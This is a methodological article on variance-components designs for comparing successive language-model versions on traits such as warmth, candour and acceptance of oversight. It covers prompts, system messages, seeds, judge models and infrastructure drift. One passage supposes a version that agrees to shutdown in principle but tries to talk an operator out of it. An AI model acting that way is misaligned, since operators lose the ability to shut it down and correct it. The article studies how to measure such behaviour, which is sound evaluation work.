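# Separating differences between model versions from prompt, seed and system-message variation: variance-components designs

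## Why one score per model version is not enough

In a variance-components design, an analyst measures something repeatedly under deliberately varied conditions to work out how much of the spread in the scores comes from each condition. Psychologists developed the approach for testing people, under the name generalizability theory. Researchers now apply it to large language models, including to compare successive releases. When a developer replaces one model with the next, evaluators want to know whether the new one is warmer, more candid, or more willing to accept human oversight. They usually judge this by comparing scores, but scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the release.

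Suppose an evaluator compares the warmth of two successive versions of a model, A and B. In the test prompt, a user who has just failed to get a job asks what to do. A second language model rates each reply from 0 (cold) to 10 (warm). The evaluator also supplies a system message, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator places before a conversation. This one describes a general-purpose assistant. Version A scores 7.0 and version B scores 6.2, so the evaluator reports that the new version is colder. A colleague repeats the test with a system message written for a bank's help desk, which asks for short, professional answers. Both scores fall, and version B now scores higher than version A.

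| System message | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Bank help desk | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 6.0 |

Neither of them made a mistake, but each had only one score per version, and a single score depends on both the version and the measurement conditions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, opens with a similar example in which a colleague re-runs a benchmark of ten models a day later. The top two models swap places, although only the prompt template, the random seed and the choice of human raters have changed.

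### What goes into a response

A version is one released or saved state of a model, with a particular set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an identifier such as claude-opus-4-8 refers to a single snapshot of a Claude model, and the company ships any update under a new identifier. Other names, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a new snapshot behind that name on November 24, with regular updates to follow. Someone who scores "chat-latest" in October and again in December may be comparing two versions without knowing it. Even under a fixed identifier, Anthropic acknowledges, changes to the routing, safety classifiers and sampling software around a model occasionally produce minor differences in its behaviour.

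The prompt is the user message that elicits the scored response. It has a scenario (what the user asks about) and a wording (how the user puts it). A rejected job application is one scenario, and users can describe it in many ways. Users usually don't see the system message, which University of Virginia Research Computing describes as a hidden prompt that sets tone, role or safety constraints for the entire conversation.

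Deployment context can affect a model's answers more than the wording of the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct repeatedly compared 15 countries on a set of traits. Rewording the question significantly shifted 8.9% of the resulting country rankings, while changing the deployment context shifted 35.6%. This is only one model on an unusual task, but it suggests that testing many paraphrases under a single system message is not enough to show that a result is robust.

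Scores also vary by chance. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. The temperature setting adjusts these probabilities before the draw, with lower values concentrating the draws on the most likely tokens. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of draws, so the same model can give a different reply when the seed changes. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early draw can affect the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that happens to begin with condolences will probably end up warmer than one that begins with a list of job sites.

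The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one model received the same request for an unconventional cat name three times at each of three temperatures. At 0.2, all three answers were "Sir Whiskerflame", with or without the surname "von Purrington". At 0.7, one of the three was "Sir Whiskerflame of the Midnight Snack".

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs may still produce different outputs. A run is one response drawn from a given version, prompt, system message and settings. Two runs under these same conditions can differ because of the seed or because of computation that the evaluator does not control.

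Leaving settings at their defaults does not always keep them the same across model versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a changed default for effort, the setting that governs how much the model reasons. Requests that omit it run at medium on Opus 5.5 but ran at high on Opus 5, so a script that omits effort and changes only the model's name also changes the effort level. Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature, either. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any value other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

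### How a response becomes a score

A reply is text, and somebody has to turn it into a number. One way is to give the model a personality questionnaire and count its answers. *More Than Just Style* (2026) did so with items that offer a "Feeling" answer. One model chose that answer 63% of the time without guidance, 93.5% of the time under a prompt that encouraged it and 8.7% under a prompt that encouraged the opposite. Extra training toward the same two preferences moved the figure less, to 82.6% and 39.1%. The other two models showed the same pattern. For anyone comparing versions this is uncomfortable, since a change of instructions moved the score further than a change of weights did. (The study used the questionnaire only to check that its guidance had worked, and turned to situational tasks for behaviour.)

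Open-ended replies need a rater, often another language model (a judge model) that follows a written scoring instruction. The judge adds its own variation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that every user of a judge chooses one wording of that instruction, and the scores include whatever variance that choice adds. Having the judge score the same reply ten times will not reveal that variance, because the wording never changes.

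Some behaviours are naturally scored as a rate, such as the share of runs in which a model admits an error or agrees to let an operator shut it down. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) takes this approach to a commercial question, repeating identical queries and counting the brands that models recommend. Estimating a rate requires repeated runs, but a rate estimated from one prompt applies only to that prompt.

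### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. The four warmth scores in the table have a mean of 5.9 and a variance of 0.75, which is the sum of three parts. Replacing every score with the mean for its version, 5.8 or 6.0, gives a variance of 0.01. Replacing every score with the mean for its system message, 6.6 or 5.2, gives 0.49. The remaining 0.25 arises because version A scores higher as a general assistant, and version B higher at the bank, than the version and system-message means together would predict. Statisticians call this an interaction, a difference between versions that changes with the prompt or system message.

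The components sum to 0.75 (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.25), and version accounts for just over 1% of that total. Yet the evaluator saw a drop of 0.8 points and the colleague a rise of 1.2.

Each cell of the table holds a single run, so the 0.25 combines interaction with chance variation between runs, and only repeated runs can separate the two. A proper variance component is also an estimate for the wider set of prompts, system messages and runs that the observed scores represent, and four scores are far too few to estimate it.

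Real models can show the same pattern of small chance variation and larger shifts with context. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured personality traits five times under neutral conditions and found minimal variance between repetitions. When it placed the models in imagined locations, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, the traits shifted in ways that differed between models. An evaluator who ran only the five neutral repetitions could reasonably have trusted the scores without learning that the setting affected them.

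### One error term becomes several

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In classical test theory, the older framework for judging tests, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a single error term. That term combines all sources of error, such as a hard question, a strict marker or a bad morning, so an analyst who finds the error too large can't tell which of these to fix.

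In *Theory of Generalizability*, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalize from a single observation to a universe of observations. Those observations need not be equivalent, which suits system messages rather well. In *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) worked out the case in which two aspects of the measuring procedure vary at once.

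Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam published the full treatment of generalizability theory, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, report that most researchers date the theory from that monograph, though the work behind it was done mainly in the 1960s and its origins could be traced to the 1920s. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, described it briefly as a theory of "the multifaceted errors of a behavioral measurement". Robert Brennan's book *Generalizability Theory* followed in 2001.

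Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) illustrates the separate sources of error with a hypothetical study of writing ability, in which people write essays on several set topics and several raters mark every essay. Differences between people account for 0.25 of a total variance of 0.64. Topics account for 0.06 and raters for 0.02. Another 0.15 comes from people doing better on some topics than on others, and 0.04 from raters ranking the same people differently. The remaining 0.12 is residual variance. Classical theory would combine most of this variance into a single error term. Separating it shows that topics contribute more error than raters, and Brennan concludes that more topics would improve the measurement, while a fourth rater would hardly help.

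The same design works for language models, with versions in place of people, prompts in place of essay topics, and judge models in place of raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variation in scores this way among test items, prompt variants and repeated runs. It requires all variants of a prompt to measure the same thing, with the task, scoring rubric and answer format unchanged. Without a rule like this, an analyst could count a change in what the prompt measures as measurement error.

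In this theory, a facet is a set of similar measurement conditions, any of which the investigator could have used. Prompts form one facet, system messages another, and runs a third. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to describe and tell apart. The universe of generalization is the whole set of conditions over which a claim should hold, and the investigator decides what belongs in it. An object's average over that set is its universe score. Gleser and colleagues called this average the ideal basis for decisions and added that one can only infer it from the available scores.

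The theory also distinguishes two kinds of study. A G study (for generalizability) collects scores under many combinations of conditions and estimates the variance components. A D study (for decision) uses those estimates to project how dependable another design would be. Brennan's advice about the fourth rater is a small example, and another would be a projection for a design with twice as many system messages and half as many runs.

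### Version as the object of measurement

Version is the object of measurement rather than another facet like prompt, system message or run. A data file doesn't show this difference because it stores all four as columns, and statistical software will accept version as a factor like any other.

Model version could be a facet, meaning one of the conditions of measurement, in a different study. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) concerns automated essay scoring, where the aim is to distinguish between the candidates who wrote the essays. It treats model versions, seeds and prompt designs as possible measurement conditions, because a candidate's mark ought not to depend on which version did the marking. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise treats the language model and the prompt as parts of the instrument. But when someone asks whether version B is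 warmer than version A, the versions are the objects of measurement, and variation across prompts, system messages and runs obscures the difference between them. Brennan notes that the objects of measurement "are not usually called a 'facet'", and that custom is worth keeping when versions are what is being compared.

The choice of object of measurement changes what a reliability figure means. *The Dice Roll Method* reports a coefficient that treats differences between prompts as signal and averages over models. A high value means that the procedure distinguishes prompts dependably, which it could do even if it could not tell one model from another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) instead takes the AI system as the object of measurement, and observes that earlier applications to language models had taken the test item. Readers should therefore check what a generalizability coefficient distinguishes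 before citing it as evidence about versions.

When version is the object of measurement, the evaluator's report from the invented case needs rewording. "Version B is colder" described one prompt, one system message and one run, and the colleague's table cell supports the opposite conclusion equally well. The two means, 5.8 and 6.0, are close, but they cover only two of the many system messages that operators write. A claim that the character changed between versions means that their universe scores differ, so that version B is warmer or colder than version A when averaged over all the prompts, system messages and runs the claim covers.

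## Deciding what a claim about a version should hold across

Before collecting any replies, the evaluator has to decide, for each source of variation, which conditions a claim about a version covers. A source is fixed if the claim is only about the levels in the study, and random if those levels stand in for a larger set whose other members would have served just as well. This choice doesn't change the scores, but it changes the claim and the error that goes with it.

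Brennan's essay-test example has three topics and two raters. A hypothetical investigator, Smith, wants to know how well people write on topics in general, so she treats topics as random. Differences between people's universe scores have a variance of 0.25, and the error in comparing people who sat the same test has a variance of 0.09. Her generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in people's average scores that reflects real differences between them, is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. A second investigator, Jones, would use the same three topics every time he repeated the test, so he treats them as fixed. Some people do better on some topics than on others, which accounts for 0.05 of Smith's error variance. Jones counts that 0.05 as real differences between people because he wants to know how well they write on these three topics. His coefficient is 0.30/0.34, or 0.88.

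The essays are the same, but Jones gets the better figure by asking a narrower question. Brennan points out that Jones cannot logically infer anything about other topics. Fixing the raters as well would not help, because every repetition of the test would then use identical conditions. The error would be zero by definition, and Brennan objects that "no measurement procedure is that precise".

The US standards institute NIST makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks in its report AI 800-3 (2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the broader set of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

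### The fixed-effect fallacy

Either choice is legitimate, but it is a mistake to calculate the error as if the prompts were fixed and then word the conclusion as if they were random. Psycholinguists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for the same brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first.

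An evaluator can make the same mistake with a single prompt. Suppose the evaluator who compared versions A and B now draws 50 replies to the rejected job applicant from each version, keeping the general-assistant system message. The averages are again 7.0 and 6.2. If each version's replies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the version gap of −0.8 has a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −1.2 to −0.4, which makes the claim that version B is colder look secure.

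That interval is correct for one message from one applicant. It leaves out the possibility that the gap would be different on another prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation of single replies and τ the standard deviation of the gap from one prompt to the next. With p prompts, and r runs of each prompt per version, the estimated gap has this variance:

variance of the gap = τ²/p + 2σ²/(p × r)

An analyst who treats the prompts as fixed drops the first term. The table shows the effect when τ and σ are both 1 point.

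| Replies per version | Standard error, prompts fixed | Standard error, prompts random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs of one prompt | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 500 runs of one prompt | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 runs of each of 25 prompts | 0.20 | 0.28 |

With one prompt and 50 runs, the interval for a claim about prompts in general is −2.8 to 1.2. Ten times as many runs barely narrow it, although they make the interval for that one prompt much narrower. Spreading the original 50 runs over 25 prompts narrows the interval for prompts in general far more.

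The one-prompt study also provides no information about τ, because one prompt can't show how the gap varies between prompts. The evaluator has to guess τ or borrow an estimate from elsewhere. Wells and Windschitl (1999) wrote that the means and error estimates from three psychology experiments had no real value because the experiments had failed to sample several instances of the category they studied.

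The false alarms can be common. Suppose A and B are equally warm on average over all prompts, and the gap on individual prompts is normally distributed around zero. With the figures above, a fixed-prompt test at the 5% level would declare a difference in about 70% of studies with one prompt and 50 runs, and in about 90% with 500 runs. More runs make false alarms more common because the test gets better at detecting the gap on the one prompt it uses.

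Psychologists have found the same thing with people and words. In the simulations of Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that ignored one of the two sources produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues report that the rate often exceeds 50% under realistic conditions. In their own simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, modelling that variation reduced the standardized effect by 17% on average when 16 participants saw 64 stimuli. When 64 participants saw 16 stimuli, the reduction was 67%. Many runs of a few prompts is the second arrangement. (Participants and runs are not the same thing, but they play the same part in the calculation.)

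The remedy is to model both sources of variation. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, proposed mixed-effects models, which combine fixed sources, such as two experimental conditions, with random ones, such as words. They attributed the long neglect of the problem partly to older methods that made it awkward to treat participants and stimuli as random at once. A mixed-effects model can't make up for too few words, though. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that when every participant sees the same stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect typically does not approach certainty, however many participants are added. It levels off at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and may be low.

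Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues objected in 1999, in a reply that Schuurman (2011) summarises, that Clark's argument assumes experimenters sample their words randomly and independently for each condition. In practice, experimenters often match the words between conditions, which removes much of the bias. Evaluators of language models can go further and give both versions exactly the same prompts. A hard or chilly prompt then lowers both scores, so it cannot create a gap by itself. But identical prompts do not remove τ. If version B is colder to job applicants and warmer to new parents, the average gap still depends on how many prompts from each group the evaluator included.

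The fallacy has affected a well-known claim about language models. The GSM-Symbolic study took 100 school mathematics problems, generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models, letting the difficulty of the underlying problems vary at random and resampling whole problems instead of single answers. Tested individually, only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still do a little worse on the variants, but 100 problems are too few to establish this for each of them.

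### Fixed or random, source by source

A study of two versions involves at least seven sources of variation. The table gives the claim that follows from each choice. For two of the sources, one choice does not lead to a useful claim.

| Source | Claim if fixed | Claim if random |
|---|---|---|
| Version | These named releases differ | Releases in this product line tend to differ |
| Scenario | Holds in the listed situations | Holds in situations of this kind |
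| Wording | Holds for these exact sentences | Holds however a user puts the request |
| System message | Holds in one operator's product | Holds across operators' products |
| Temperature | Holds at the settings tested | None that anyone needs |
| Run | None that anyone needs | Holds for the replies users will get next |
| Judge model | Holds as this judge scores it | Holds as any comparable judge would score it |

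**Version** is normally a fixed factor. An evaluator picks A and B by name because a developer is replacing one with the other, so the claim doesn't need to cover other releases that might have come out instead. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, treat the experimental condition as fixed and participants and stimuli as random, and two versions can take the place of two conditions in that design. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) also treats the models it compares as "fixed cases, not independent population draws" while it resamples the questions.

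A variance estimated from two versions rests on a single difference, so it is a very poor estimate of how much releases vary in general. With two or three versions, the useful results are the differences between versions and the errors on those differences.

Treating models as random makes sense when the question is about a population of models rather than particular versions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treated 16 language models as random because it examined what language models in general get wrong when they judge teaching. Someone with twenty successive releases could likewise treat them as random to estimate how much a typical update changes warmth. Evaluators can also make this choice unknowingly when they copy a software example. In aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to a statistical package, the task is the object of measurement, and variation between models counts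 as error, along with variation between prompts and runs. An evaluator who used that setup to compare A with B would count the difference between them as error.

**Scenarios** are random in most studies of character, because a claim that one version is "warmer" covers more situations than anyone can write down. They are fixed when the study includes every situation the claim covers. For example, a company might name six situations in which its model must accept being shut down, and want to know only whether the new version does so in all six.

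Evaluators usually write scenarios themselves rather than drawing them at random. Calling such scenarios random means that others of the same kind could have taken their place, so the claim applies only to scenarios of that kind. If all twenty involve somebody losing a job, the result is about warmth toward people who have lost jobs, regardless of what the statistical software assumes.

**System messages** are where two careful people can most easily want different things. A researcher who says that version B is colder means colder in banks, homework apps and shops alike, so the system messages have to be random. The bank has one system message and will go on using it. For the bank, that message is fixed, and the result it needs is the one in the help-desk row of the earlier table, where B was the warmer version. The shift in the gap between the two system messages is error to the researcher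 and useful information to the bank, just as the topic effects were error to Smith and signal to Jones. (Some people would dispute that dependence on context should count as error even for the researcher.)

The researcher has the harder job because most operators keep their system messages private, so any collection of them is partly guesswork. The collection should probably include the case of no system message, which many evaluators use without recording it as a choice. A few messages written by one person in one sitting will resemble each other more than real ones do, so they will understate how much real system messages vary.

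Evaluators should choose a few **temperatures** that people use, such as 0, 0.7 and 1, and report the version gap at each, rather than average over randomly sampled temperatures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, in which Solomon Messing sets out a framework called total evaluation error, compares temperature to a dose. A doctor testing a drug gives it at several chosen doses and looks at the response to each, because an average over random doses would describe a treatment no patient receives. Messing adds that the effect of temperature on the spread of outputs isn't linear, so results at the two ends don't reliably predict the middle.

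If a developer allows only the default temperature, a claim about a version holds only at that temperature. The same reasoning applies to the effort setting.

**Runs** are always a random factor, because users care about what a version is likely to reply to them, not what it replied on one of the evaluator's draws. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the common practice of treating one reply per prompt as representative as a form of the fixed-effect fallacy, because chance variation between replies is then mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Using the same random seed in every run makes the study easier to repeat, but the result still comes from one draw. A shared seed also doesn't make sampling equivalent across two versions, because they assign different probabilities to the next token and the same random number can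 select different words.

**Judge models** are usually fixed, for the same reason versions are. Messing notes that researchers select them with intent and generally do not seek to generalize to a population of judges. The claim is then about warmth as that judge scores it. This is a restriction because a judge may score one version higher for its style. Averaging more replies will not reveal such a bias, but adding a second judge might. With two or three judges, the evaluator can report the gap between versions for each, and if its direction differs between judges, the claim has to name the judge. If the possible wordings of the judge's scoring instruction all describe the same scale, it is better to treat the wording as random, because any of them would have been suitable.

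### When two wordings are interchangeable

Likewise, an evaluator can treat prompt wordings as random only if they all measure the same thing. Messing requires the task, scoring method, answer format, inserted content and reasoning level to stay the same. For a study of character, this comes down to checking that the wordings ask for the same thing, that they call for an answer in the same form, and that the model reasons at the same setting.

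In the job applicant example, the original wording might be "I didn't get the job I interviewed for. What should I do now?" A paraphrase that passes is "The company I interviewed with turned me down. What do you think I should do next?" Both report the same event, ask for advice, and leave the form of the answer open.

"I didn't get the job I interviewed for. List three things I should do now" fails because a list of three actions leaves little room for sympathy. A version that follows instructions closely would score as colder because it gave the list it was asked for. Adding "think step by step before you answer" fails the reasoning check. "I'm devastated, I didn't get the job" asks the same question, but the user now expresses distress, so the reply shows how the version responds to distress. That wording is worth including in the study as a separate scenario.

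Prompts that test willingness to accept oversight can elicit an opinion ("Should an AI let its operators shut it down?") or an action ("We are shutting you down in five minutes, please save your work"). A version could agree with shutdown in principle and still try to talk the operator out of it. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, which is the result of most interest.

A single badly worded prompt can account for most of the variance in a model's score. Messing tested prompt variants on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Across four acceptable variants, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt-related terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth variant omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until they were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the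 prompt-related share to 70%. A reader would conclude from that figure that the models were very sensitive to phrasing, when most of the effect came from the missing instruction.

Some studies mix the two kinds of change on purpose. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) ran 15 small models under five variants: a paraphrase, a reordering of the instructions, three worked examples, a different output format and a change of framing. This is a sensible way to show how many evaluation choices affect a score. But the spread over all five variants does not estimate sensitivity to wording, so using it that way in the formula above would be a mistake.

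Prompts can also differ in ways that nobody intended. The mathematics variants in GSM-Symbolic were supposed to match the originals apart from names and numbers. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the variants were systematically larger, which also made the arithmetic harder. Accounting for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. A character study could have the same problem if, say, a second batch of paraphrases were longer or more polite than the first.

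An evaluator should settle all this by reading the wordings, before seeing any scores. Odd results from equivalent wordings are the variation the study is meant to measure, so they are not a reason to drop a paraphrase. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes research in which language models chose between two outcomes of a moral dilemma. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Changing "Respond with one word only" to "Can you respond with one word only?" also altered their judgments. Neither edit changes the moral question or the kind of answer wanted, so both belong in the wording facet. If the evaluator removed wordings because their results differed, the agreement among the rest would be a product of that selection.

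### One training run per version

Even a study with plenty of interchangeable wordings and a broad set of system messages compares only two particular models. Training has random draws of its own, separate from the ones that produce a reply. As *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples), the seed affects the order in which training examples arrive and the starting values of some of the weights. Repeating the training with another seed gives a somewhat different model. A released version is usually the product of one such training run, so a measured gap has three parts:

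measured gap = effect of the intended changes + luck of the two training runs + measurement error

Adding more prompts, system messages and runs shrinks only the last part. The first two parts cannot be separated because each version has only one training run. The one-prompt comparison has the same problem, with prompts in place of training runs.

How much the training seed matters depends heavily on what is being trained and measured. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each on the same data with different seeds and scored how harmful their responses were. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Two "versions" whose scores differ by 0.09 could therefore differ only in their training seed. Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness substantially over the original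 model in every case.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to questions of character. It trained three models in five ways on mixtures of politically slanted material, using three seeds, and scored how far their answers agreed with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. A shift of 0.05 could therefore be well outside the variation between seeds for one model but well within it for another.

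Variation across seeds is just as uneven on ordinary skills. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds and found a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (variance 12.83) on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and about 0.3 points (variance 0.07) on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on trivia questions ranged from 0.520 to 0.522 over three seeds with one training method, and from 0.665 to 0.699 over four seeds with another.

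These studies all start from an existing model and repeat only the later training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* notes that in one of its experiments every repeat also began from the same partly trained model, so the repeats could not capture the variation of the full process. Repeating the whole training of a leading model several times would be extremely expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* says that even repeated fine-tuning is rare because of its cost. Only the developer can repeat the training of a closed model. The published figures suggest that chance variation in training is sometimes large enough to matter, but they can't be used to correct for it in a particular release.

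The bank can ignore this because its customers will use only version B, not the models that other training seeds would have produced. But a developer who wants to claim that a new training method made the model more candid needs several models trained with each method, with training run as a random factor nested within method. With only one model per method, the developer can say only that this version is more candid than the last.

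## Collecting responses so that version is not mixed up with other changes

After deciding what the claim covers, the evaluator collects replies so that only the version differs systematically between A and B. The standard design is a fully crossed grid, in which both versions receive every prompt under every system message. Suppose the evaluator has 20 prompts and five system-message conditions: the general assistant, the bank help desk, a homework app, a shop, and no system message. With two runs of each combination, the grid needs 2 × 20 × 5 × 2 = 400 replies.

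Reusing old scores breaks the crossed design. If version A's scores come from last year's prompts and version B's from this year's, the prompts are nested within versions, and no analysis can separate a difference in warmth between the versions from a difference between the two sets of prompts.

Each combination of version, prompt and system message is a cell, and each cell needs at least two runs. With only one, as in the first warmth table, run noise is indistinguishable from the three-way interaction, a version gap that depends on the particular pairing of prompt and system message. Two runs of the same cell differ only by chance, so half their squared difference estimates the run variance. If version A scores 7.3 and 6.7 in one cell, the estimate is 0.6²/2, or 0.18. An estimate from one cell is very imprecise, but this grid has 200 cells to average over.

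### Sending the requests

1. Save every prompt and system message as a file, so that both versions receive exactly the same characters.
2. List all 400 requests in pairs. The two requests in a pair share a prompt, a system message and a run number, and go to different versions.
3. Shuffle the pairs, and toss a coin in each for which version goes first. Send the first runs and the second runs on different days.
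4. Send each request as a new conversation, with no tools or memory and with every setting written out.
5. Save the whole response before anyone scores it.
6. When all the replies are in, have the judge model score them in one session, in shuffled order and without version names.

Interleaving the versions keeps time of day, server load and gradual changes to the service from varying with version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million calls, varying the form of the question, but collected the forms one after another instead of interleaving them. Thirteen of its 23 model configurations took a week or more to collect. Early and late replies therefore came from different forms, and Huang could not check whether a configuration had drifted in the meantime. Huang also collected the maximum-effort replies from Claude Sonnet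 4.6 about two weeks after the rest, so a difference between those replies and the model's replies at other effort levels could be due to the difference in dates.

The judge needs the same care because it is usually a hosted model too. If it scores A's replies in June and B's in September, any change in the judge between those months will look like a difference between the versions.

Evaluators can run both versions side by side only while both are available, and Anthropic retires each model identifier on its own schedule. An evaluator who has to reuse old replies should follow Huang's advice to collect replies for some of the same cells again and report how much they have changed before merging the two sets.

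For each call, the log should contain the exact identifier, the date and time, the full request, all the settings, the raw response and the token counts. The evaluator should check that the identifier is not an alias, because some aliases look like exact identifiers. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Token counts can reveal text that the evaluator did not write. Huang found that requests with a fixed thinking budget used exactly 29 more input tokens than otherwise identical requests with thinking off, so the provider must have added them.

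### Why temperature zero does not give identical replies

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most probable token at every step, but replies can still vary between runs. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up the numbers inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference decides which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this, because the probabilities can still change even when the random draws are the same.

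The effect of hardware and inference settings depends on what is being scored. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with eight batch sizes, three numerical precisions and three types of GPU. For each factor, the standard deviation of accuracy was only about 0.5% to 0.6% of the mean.

Free text varies more. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each at temperature zero. The number of distinct replies averaged 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini, or roughly five to seven different texts per prompt, and 9% for a Llama model running locally. Any change of wording counted as a new reply, so these figures don't show whether a score for warmth would have changed. The study is small, and it describes its Llama model inconsistently.

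Small differences in how a short test is run can change a model's score substantially. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on five computing clusters and found that its score on a 30-problem mathematics test varied by up to 8%. Chance may account for part of this variation, since changing only the random seed gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

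Even if temperature zero were perfectly repeatable, it would be a poor choice for most studies of character, because most users talk to a model at a higher temperature. Suppose that at that temperature, version A opens with condolences in 55% of its replies to the job applicant, and version B in 45%. At temperature zero, A might always do so and B never, exaggerating a small difference. If the rates were instead 95% and 55%, both versions might always offer condolences at temperature zero, hiding a large difference.

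Run noise can also differ between models. Huang resent identical prompts at temperature 1 after days or weeks, and the answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 85.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna. An evaluator therefore needs repeated runs of both versions, rather than using one version's run variance for the other.

### Changes behind a fixed identifier

According to Anthropic, when a previously stable model identifier starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the infrastructure around the model. The published evidence of such changes varies widely in quality.

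Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using 768 matched calls with the same identifier and client program. With thinking off, the effect of answer-option order went from −0.176 to −0.091, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of asking "do you oppose?" instead of "do you approve?" stayed at −0.273. At the low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs. By August, it had also begun to refuse two dilemmas about a vet.

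This is fairly good evidence that behaviour changed under a fixed identifier. The size of the change is less certain, because the order effect was estimated from only 11 matched groups of questions. Two larger comparisons did find similar drops of 41% to 48%. The cause is unknown, but the client put the current date into each request, so the date may have contributed.

The date alone can affect a model's scores. Some providers insert the current date into the system message without showing it to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine open models on six benchmarks and varied only that date, covering all of 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by 2.5 percentage points on average in multiple-choice tests and by 7.75 points on school mathematics problems. The largest gap was 14 points.

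Since nothing else changed, there is strong evidence that the date caused these differences. But comparing the best and worst days of a year exaggerates the difference an evaluator would typically see. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of mean accuracy, about the same as across six rewordings of the system message. These benchmarks measure ability, and the date's effect on warmth or candour could be larger or smaller.

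They also tested GPT-5.1 for one week in December 2025. Its scores differed by up to 4% between days, while two runs on the same day always gave the same score. This evidence is weaker because they could not set the date themselves, and any other overnight change at OpenAI would have produced the same pattern.

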